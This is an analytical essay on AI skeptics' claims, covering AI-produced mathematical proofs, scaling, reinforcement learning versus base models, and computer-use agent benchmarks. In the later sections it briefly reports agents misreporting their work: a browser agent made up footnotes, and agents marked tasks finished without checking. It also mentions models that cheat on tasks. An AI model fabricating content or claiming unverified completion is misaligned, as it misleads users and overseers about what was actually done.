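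$$k^2 + 2k - 3$$

tiles. For $k = 2$ that is five, and for $k = 45$ it is 2,112. The solver also has to prove that no arrangement takes fewer. The usual proof relies on a theorem that Paul Erdős and George Szekeres published in 1935, which says that any list of $k^2$ different numbers contains $k$ that steadily rise or steadily fall, though they need not be next to each other.

Critics object that contest problems only require recombining known techniques, and this is true of Olympiad problems. The organizers have to choose problems that a well-prepared teenager can solve in an hour or two, so no solution can depend on a theory that nobody has taught. But Chollet had said in June 2024 that language models had very little ability to recombine known pieces, which is what a contest proof requires. The gold-level results are strong evidence that this claim is false of reasoning models, but they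 are not evidence about how the models do on problems that known techniques aren't enough to solve.

### FrontierMath and its errors

FrontierMath, which the research organization Epoch AI launched in November 2024, is closer to research. Mathematicians wrote its problems for the test, each with a definite answer that a program can check. The hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

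Astra was tested on a corrected version of the test. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and its June 2026 revision left 43 problems in Tier 4. Some early models may have lost points for right answers, but this can't explain much of the change. If 42% of the original 50 problems had errors, 29 were sound, and the best early model, which scored 5%, got only two or three right.

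A more serious concern is that OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems. Epoch disclosed this only after the launch, and outsiders have to trust that OpenAI did not train on those problems. FrontierMath also checks only the final answer, so a model can succeed by guessing well, without the proof a mathematician would want. Open problems avoid both weaknesses.

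### Open problems and 722 manuscripts

Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved ones. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. Weil had presented a useful literature search as the discovery of new solutions.

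By May 2026, OpenAI had announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, kept the results it judged significant enough, and sorted them into 372 groups. That is about one group for every eleven problems, which only approximates a success rate because OpenAI left out results it considered minor and a group can answer more than one question. The average result took about as much computation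 as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro. The results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had ruined an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but the true error rate could be higher, since hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. A company representative acknowledged that OpenAI had published about half of the results without fully verifying them, according to Fakti's *OpenAI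 publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings.

Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean. In *After the heroes* (2026), Neal McBurnett writes that he downloaded all of these proofs and checked that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. Such a check makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but a person still has to confirm that the code proves the theorem in the paper's title. For results without a Lean proof, the only check is for a mathematician to read them.

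### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI's best-known result came a month before the manuscripts. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. If $u$ is the velocity of the fluid at each point, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ an outside force such as stirring, then for a fluid that can't be compressed

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f$$

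The term $(u \cdot \nabla)u$ makes the problem hard because it lets the fluid's motion feed back on itself, which can strengthen small swirls. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time (a blowup). In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each.

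On September 8, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that a blowup can happen. In the proof, a smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion, and a vortex spirals inward and stretches, its core shrinking as it spins faster, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). As many as 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours, which is at most about 100 years of work by a single agent. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing cost about $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

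Mathematicians generally believe the proof, mainly because the Lean version compiles. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said that, if the proof held up, it would be the most important by an AI model to date by a significant margin. The Clay Institute said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled", but that it would take its time reviewing the proof. The institute's rules allow an outside force, so the result counts, although the version without a force remained open.

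It is less certain that the agents found the approach themselves. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and they had kept drafts in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but at first it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, including through training. Buckmaster told NPR that he still believed OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about his approach than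 the company admitted.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute, but it shows how an open problem can be contaminated. Nobody had published the answer, yet a model may have had an unfair hint about where to look. Even with a hint, the model would have had a lot left to do, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not finished their own proof. But a hint would weaken the evidence that the model had found the approach by itself.

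On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper in which they claim a blowup with no outside force. The paper relies on a file of numerical data that they did not release with it, so nobody else could fully check the result.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge made a larger claim the same day. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for numbers $s$ greater than 1 is the sum

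$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of one half. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes up to $x$ can differ from a standard estimate. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives the example of primes below one million, where the estimate is 78,627 and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error grows roughly as fast as $\sqrt{x}$.

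One of OpenAI's October manuscripts had proved a weaker version, in which no zero has a real part above 7/8. That limits the error to roughly $x^{7/8}$. For primes up to $10^{24}$, ignoring smaller factors, this allows an error of about $10^{21}$, compared with about $10^{12}$ under the full hypothesis.

Alpöge wrote that he had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's model. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean, certified the proof in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints. They confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs checked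 the proof. One of the people who publicly claimed to have found a fatal flaw got a lot of attention online, but experts say everything has held up, according to Singal in *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026).

Alpöge said the same method proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of similar functions, but the joint statement certifies only the proof of the original hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that, as of early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, and that its president had pointed out that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

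### Solving a problem that someone else has posed

These results refute LeCun's March 2025 claim. A retrieval system can't look up a proof that nobody has written, and at least two of the proofs have passed checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI.

Marcus replied two days after the Riemann announcement. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided the work over months.

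Alpöge's account partly supports this. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. In a news report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse.

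Earlier attempts also suggest that the guidance mattered. In August 2026, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem, as Howlett wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. In September, OpenAI tried its model on all six Millennium problems then open, and the model solved only Navier–Stokes. Neither attempt isolates the effect of the guidance, since the models may have improved by November and nobody has rerun the work without Alpöge.

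Guidance is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's results, because its staff probably couldn't have guided the work on 4,000 problems in any detail. However, OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders can't check how much help they contained. If the October results mostly hold up, a model can solve many open problems without an expert on each one guiding it.

Marcus also argued that mathematics is a special case. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in medicine or business, where nobody can formally verify an answer. Marcus had predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and so far he seems to have been right. He compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that did not generalize to much else.

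The comparison with Deep Blue understates how general the new systems are. IBM's machine could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers legal questions. Brute force is also a poor description of how the proof was found. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, but a mathematician can try unlimited definitions and intermediate results, so a blind search would get nowhere. The model had to be good at picking promising steps. It is fair to ask whether that skill is useful in fields without a proof checker, and proving theorems can't settle that.

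### Finding a new method

An old problem can be solved without a new method, by combining known techniques that nobody had thought to combine. A new method is an idea missing from the literature, and the best sign of its value is that it helps with other problems too.

Many mathematicians thought the Riemann hypothesis would test this. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Patel in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that solving them will take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Zador recounts in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao said in October that AI still couldn't make progress on the hypothesis, that it would take something beyond current AI, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks later.

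Tao is not the kind of skeptic Marcus is, and he knows both the mathematics and the tools. But his forecast followed steps 3 and 4 of the skeptics' argument. He judged that current methods lacked something essential and inferred a delay of decades. Other forecasters were also surprised. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

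Mathematicians have not agreed on whether the proof contains a new method, because nobody yet understands it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it, says in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that we know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". James Maynard of the University of Oxford thinks it is too early to tell how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques.

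His colleague Jonathan Keating says OpenAI's proof of the weaker version uses many familiar ideas that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. But at first glance, Alpöge and Claude's proof seems to him to use "completely different ingredients".

Others have been quicker to judge. Two days after the announcement, Marcus wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts, and he called it inelegant because it ran to 250,000 pages. No one could have digested its 17 million lines of code by then. Page count is also a poor measure of elegance. Alpöge has apologized for a joke about that figure, and one team has compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, according to Datta. Zador also thinks the proof needed no new kind of mathematics and resembles Deep Blue's brute force. But he bases this partly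 on an automatic analysis of which fields the steps come from, and he warns that he is not a mathematician.

If they turn out to be right, the hypothesis would have been provable with existing tools all along, and people had overestimated what it required. Skeptics would need another example, because a problem that never called for a new method can't show that models are unable to invent one. It would also mean that experts are not very good at telling in advance which problems need new ideas.

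The Navier–Stokes proof is no easier to judge. It runs to 166 pages, and several mathematicians told NPR that it was virtually unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks that it didn't teach mathematicians much as of September, but that it could advance the field after serious rewriting. A human author would normally explain a powerful new idea in the introduction. The lack of such an explanation is evidence of poor exposition, but only weak evidence that the proof contains no such idea.

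Mathematicians also want a new method to give them concepts that explain why a statement is true, not just a proof. They call developing these concepts theory building. In an example from Hindustan Times, subtracting three from two makes no sense until someone has invented negative numbers. Nobody has yet pointed to a concept of this kind that other mathematicians have taken up from the AI proofs. The proofs are only months old, so this is weak evidence against the models.

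### Choosing which question to ask

People posed all of these problems, so none of the 2026 results tests whether a model could come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. The contest problems came from a committee, the list of 4,000 from OpenAI, and the hypothesis from Riemann, who mentioned it almost in passing in a ten-page paper. It then occupied mathematicians for 167 years and connected fields that had seemed unrelated.

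Solving a problem can involve posing smaller ones. Anyone who writes a long proof has to decide which intermediate results would be useful, and each of these is a small question. Claude seems to have chosen many of them, because Alpöge says it worked out parts of the argument that he had not mastered. But it had a clear goal to guide its choices, whereas a mathematician who starts a new line of research has no theorem to aim at and has to judge whether an answer would interest anyone.

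*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that the single term "problem-solving" hides several kinds of creativity. It criticizes a lecture Tao gave in July 2026, published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Tao divided what follows the initial solution into stages, from generating and verifying a proof to explaining it, publishing it and making it part of the standard body of knowledge. He thought AI was already strong at generating proofs and improving quickly at verifying them, while the other stages still needed people. He also wanted mathematicians to put less emphasis on being the first to prove something and more on digesting what has been proved.

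Some mathematicians think AI companies have pursued the wrong goal. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists signed a statement about "misaligned goals" between the companies and their field. Maynard, who signed it, told NPR that the problem was never only about the answer, but also about "the human understanding behind it". This is a serious complaint about how OpenAI treats mathematics, but it has little bearing on what its models can do. Kit Yates, a mathematician and popular math writer, separates the two in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult mental endeavor.

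Testing whether a model can ask good questions would be much harder than checking its proofs. No program can tell whether a conjecture is worth pursuing, and mathematicians may need years to find out. Researchers could mix conjectures from models and people, hide their sources, and see which ones mathematicians choose to work on. Until someone runs a test like this, a skeptic can reasonably say that models have not shown they can set the direction of research.

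That claim is very different from the argument's starting point, which concerned problems that most people solve at a glance. Very few people have ever posed a question that kept other mathematicians busy for a decade, so being unable to do this would not distinguish models from most people. A skeptic who wants to show that general intelligence is far off would do better to look for something that most people can do and models can't.

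## Whether the later successes came from scaling

By late 2026, language models had solved disguised planning problems, ARC puzzles and open problems in mathematics, all of which earlier models had failed to solve. These successes don't automatically refute step 3, the claim that scaling will not supply the missing ability, because a skeptic can credit them to something other than scaling. Whether the skeptic is right depends partly on what "scaling" means, and people have used the word in at least three ways.

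### What people meant by scaling

The narrowest meaning is pretraining scaling, which the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues described. In a simplified version, the model's error $L$ falls as the computation $C$ grows:

$$L \propto C^{-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.05, each 10% cut in the error multiplies the computation needed by about eight. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) also notes that the gains are predictable but that continuing them requires exponentially greater resources.

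Scaling can also mean, more broadly, using more computation of any kind, including reinforcement learning and test-time computation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended something close to this view. According to a November 2026 column in Infobae, an Argentine news site, he said he had formed a hypothesis in 2017 that cleverness and new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the length of training. The hypothesis doesn't limit training to next-word prediction, so reasoning models fit it well. But Amodei gave this account in February 2026, when he already knew how well reasoning models worked.

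The broadest meaning is the whole program of training large neural networks, whatever they learn to predict and however their parts connect.

LeCun rejects scaling in the first two senses, at least for language models, but not in the third. According to Fortune (2025), he told the news agency AFP in February 2025 that just making language models larger would not lead to human-level AI. Reasoning models already existed by then, and he later called all autoregressive models doomed. But his alternative, JEPA, consists of neural networks.

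Chollet mainly criticized pretraining. BBVA OpenMind reports his view that nobody can achieve general intelligence simply by scaling up today's deep learning. He wanted systems that adapt while solving a problem, and he accepted that o3 did so.

Marcus has made both broad and narrow claims. In a talk that O'Reilly's *AI needs a training reboot* summarizes, he asked what "other paradigms" general intelligence might need for common sense, planning, analogy and reasoning. That question casts doubt on deep learning alone, at any size. The headline of his February 2025 commentary in Fortune included the claim that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". This narrower claim was true, but it would still be true if scaling combined with a small change in method produced AGI the following year.

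### Marcus's claim that the new systems are neurosymbolic

If scaling is defined most narrowly, as making base models larger, the skeptics have a strong case. Base models still did poorly on even the original ARC puzzles in March 2026, while reasoning models had made rapid progress. Anyone who expected larger base models to solve such puzzles without further training has so far been wrong.

Chollet also attributes some of the other improvements to developers patching failures one prompt at a time. His textbook, Deep Learning with Python, says more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing models' mistakes and suggesting better answers. According to the book, even a patched prompt will fail again if it is changed slightly. Patching may explain why famous trick questions stop fooling models, but not how models solved hundreds of newly generated planning problems or proved theorems that nobody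 had proved before.

Marcus goes further and says that the companies have adopted his own proposal. Infobae reports an interview, published on November 7, 2026, in which he said that nobody merely enlarges language models any more, although companies give the public the impression that they do. He argues that since late 2023 they have surrounded their models with conventional programs. He calls this combination of neural networks and explicit programs neurosymbolic AI, and he had recommended such hybrids in his 2022 essay in Nautilus.

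There is good evidence that these programs matter. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its programming assistant. The code contained the harness but not the model. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs an action and the program carries it out. OpenAI had reported a smaller example in 2024, from its work on making a model answer in an exact format. Training alone got the model to 93% on OpenAI's test, and adding a programmed rule that blocked any departure from the format got it to 100%.

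The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for companies, also reports that his earlier agents marked tasks as finished without checking, lost track of the middle of long jobs, and failed to recover when a tool returned an error. He credits part of the improvement to harnesses that check the work, keep notes outside the model, and divide tasks among fresh copies of it.

Still, the 98.4% is a share of the harness's own code, so it doesn't measure how much of the problem-solving the harness does. Much of the code in a harness handles permissions, memory and tools. A program that blocks refunds above $500, for example, makes an assistant safer but no better at reasoning. Marcus had proposed using neural networks to recognize patterns and symbolic operations to reason. Claude Code nearly reverses these roles, since the network decides what to do and the program mostly carries it out.

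His claim fits mathematics better, because Lean is a symbolic system and explicit programs also grade many of the answers during reinforcement learning. But the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues allowed no tools, so no explicit program did the reasoning while Gemini 3.1 Pro was answering. It still solved more problems than a leading conventional planner when the problems used ordinary names.

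Marcus seems unsure how much credit to claim for today's systems. Their success supports his proposal if they are the hybrids he recommended. But he also calls the additions to language models "patches" and says that the field has to start again from zero. If the systems are patched language models, their success counts against his prediction that such models will never be good enough, so he can't easily use them as evidence for both the proposal and the prediction.

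### The case for crediting scale

A reasoning model is still a neural network that writes one token at a time. The main addition is reinforcement learning, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and trains the model to increase its average reward. This method contains no theory of reasoning, and it gives developers another way to use computation.

Pretraining makes the method practical. If a model never produces a right answer to a problem, every reward is zero and training has no success to reinforce. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the training procedure samples eight, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%. If better pretraining raises the success rate to one in ten, the chance is 57%. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal proof that no algorithm in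 this family can make progress if the base model can't generate any correct answers.

The harness also explains less of the improvement than Marcus suggests. According to Infobae, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the minimal harness rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November, and that improvement must have come from the models. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says his team deletes instructions and code that each new model makes unnecessary. He says nearly all that remains, apart from the visual interface, is for security, permissions and automatic checks.

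So the successes fit the second meaning of scaling fairly well and the third very well, but they don't show that new ideas were unimportant. Reasoning models arrived four years after GPT-3, and somebody had to find a form of reinforcement learning that worked on language models, which can take years even if the method is simple.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Researchers have tried to separate the two contributions by asking whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems, or only makes it better at finding solutions that it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

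$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

Take a test with two problems. A base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second. The scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
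| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better when each model gets one attempt per problem, but the base model can solve more of the test if it gets enough attempts and someone picks out the correct answers.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on math problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every math test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one of these tests, when both had 128 attempts, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. Programming tests and math problems with pictures gave similar results, although most of the starting models there had already had some instruction training. In a separate training run, accuracy on a single attempt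 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts steadily fell.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. Answers on AIME, an American contest used as one of the tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given question about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one attempt with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard school arithmetic questions that the base model got right, and for five of the six AIME questions that remained after they set aside one unclear case. These samples are small, but the programming results also suggest that the correct answers weren't just luck, since a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess.

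The trained models also gave less varied answers, which would hurt them over many attempts. When the researchers increased a trained model's randomness to match the base model's, it improved a little but still did worse. They concluded that the reasoning of trained models comes from the base model and can't go beyond it. Yue and colleagues' paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

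*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model failed 29 school arithmetic problems when it always chose the most probable next token, but solved them after reinforcement learning. When the researchers sampled from the original model, it solved each problem within 64 attempts. A single sampled attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time, so these problems were not far beyond the model's ability before the training.

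### Abilities beyond the base model

Other researchers think reinforcement learning can do more. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes that short training mostly brings out what is already there, but that longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning. ProRL, a 2025 paper cited in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Another 2025 paper, cited in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), claims that models learn new skills by composing old ones. That claim, if right, matters for Chollet's argument, because he said language models could hardly compose known pieces.

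*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training tends to keep a model within its existing limits. On the problems that most need a new approach, every attempt fails, so the model has no successful example to learn from. The paper argues that the model first needs some outside structure, such as a curriculum that trains it on other problems until it occasionally succeeds on the hard ones.

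Yue and colleagues found one method that clearly raised the limit: distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. A model with 7 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts each was given. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on a much larger base model, so this result doesn't show where the ability originally came from.

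The dispute is partly about what it means for a base model to contain a solution. A language model gives every token some probability, so it could produce any proof, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, given unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number.

That reply works for short problems, but on long ones, getting better at selecting familiar steps can amount to a new ability. Suppose a problem requires 30 correct decisions in a row, and a base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 95% per decision, the model will solve it 21% of the time. The base model could already make each decision correctly, but nobody could have got the whole solution by sampling from it.

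The experiments also used small models and modest amounts of training. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model given much more reinforcement learning would surpass its base model, and they suggested that training with many rounds of interaction might achieve this. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI hasn't released its base model.

These results may show that reinforcement learning has a ceiling, as skeptics sometimes argue, but they also count against step 2. If the base model could already solve the problems, its failures on the first attempt did not show that the ability was missing, and pretraining had supplied more than the skeptics thought. A skeptic can fairly answer that someone who is right once in 128 tries, and can't tell which time, doesn't know how to solve the problem. If so, reinforcement learning supplied what was missing, without symbolic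 rules inside the network or a new architecture.

Yue and colleagues also tested six reinforcement learning algorithms and found only small differences between them, which fits Amodei's hypothesis that clever methods matter little. However, on the problems most like the training set, models trained with any of the six still scored more than 40 points lower in a single attempt than the base model could in 256 attempts, so there was a lot of room for a better method to improve the score.

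### The AAAI survey

Skeptics often point out that most researchers agree with them, usually citing a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield general intelligence.

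The question doesn't specify which approaches count as current or what scaling them involves. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as a question about large language models, while TechSpot described it as one about adding computing power and data. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning as a current approach while others had only pretraining in mind. The 76% figure therefore doesn't show how many respondents doubted each kind of scaling.

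It is also unclear how well the respondents represent the field. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part, of whom about 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. Respondents could skip topics, and only a little over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. They answered before models reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad or did well on ARC-AGI-2, and some may have changed their minds since.

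Another question in the survey seems to support Marcus more directly. It asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least 50%. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* took this as a call to rely heavily on older AI methods. But it is hard to know what 50% symbolic would mean, because the answer depends on what is measured. Claude Code is almost entirely symbolic if measured by lines of code, since the neural network that makes its decisions isn't in the code, but almost entirely neural if measured by where the computation happens.

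## Unfamiliar tasks that current systems still fail

The best systems of late 2026 still fail some tasks, but a failure supports the skeptics' argument only if the task's novelty caused it. A model may instead fail because the task is too long, depends on quick or precise vision, requires information the model never received, or calls for judgment it lacks, or because the model tried to cheat.

### Simple written questions

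For years, the skeptics' best examples were short questions that almost anyone could answer. SimpleBench is a private set of 213 such questions about everyday situations, each with six answer choices, according to Epoch AI. In September 2024, the SimpleBench website said people could score over 90% and leading models scored under 50%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% by November 2025, according to SimpleBench. In June 2026, SimpleBench listed the top model, Claude Fable, at 81.9% and the average of nine human participants at 83.7%. Fable 5.1 has since scored 86.6%, according to Tabbit, a secondary source.

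The large gap between models and people in 2024 is gone, but these scores are too imprecise to show which are better now. With 213 questions, a model's score has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. The human average is even less certain, because it comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions.

*Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, defines a simple task as one that most literate people aged 12 to 70 could solve with pen and paper after an hour's training with an expert. Models can't use tools. In July 2025, traders gave a 66% chance that, at the end of 2026, people would still know of such a task that no model could solve. One participant suggested that ChatGPT had found only two s's in "Blessings", which has three. That mistake alone doesn't meet the market's standard, because every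 available model has to fail.

Simple written tasks that meet this standard are now hard to find, though there may still be some that every model fails. Models have caught up with people on SimpleBench and passed 90% on the first two sets of ARC puzzles. Easy tasks that models fail are now more common when the model has to operate a computer.

### Long tasks on a computer

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), an Epoch AI employee described how agents failed at one of the dullest parts of the job, moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. This takes a person about two hours. Claude had trouble copying and pasting the text and ended up reading it one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

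*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests this kind of work more systematically, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an employee's details from an old report, while a new email changes what it should claim. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, according to Epoch AI, but it gets a partial score for passing some.

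The best agent in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%. It might seem that the agent usually did nearly everything right and slipped at the end. But if each completed task counts as 100%, the average score on the others was

$$\frac{54.8 - 20.6}{100 - 20.6} \approx 43\%$$

so Opus 4.8 typically got less than half the credit on the tasks it failed.

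Scores have risen since. Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks, about twice as many as Opus 4.8, according to Steel.dev, which tracks published results. The Chinese model described in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) did about as well in August as Opus 4.8 had in June.

| System | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% |
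| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The companies reported the last three results themselves, and Anthropic changed some of the tasks and grading for Fable 5.1, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, partial scores seem to be a poor guide to how many tasks a system completes. Sai's was only five points below Fable 5.1's, but Sai completed far fewer tasks. The 72.6% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra is also a partial score, and it covers only a subset of the tasks, so it isn't comparable with the 20.6%.

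Two people completed each *OSWorld 2.0* task while the researchers were checking it, so the tasks are possible. But the paper's human comparison measures how long people take, not how often they pass every checkpoint on the first attempt.

Novelty doesn't seem to be the main cause of the failures. Tasks such as expense claims and travel bookings are familiar, and Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the older OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes. Task length matters more. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. But length can't be the whole explanation, since both models also failed more than three-quarters of the shorter tasks.

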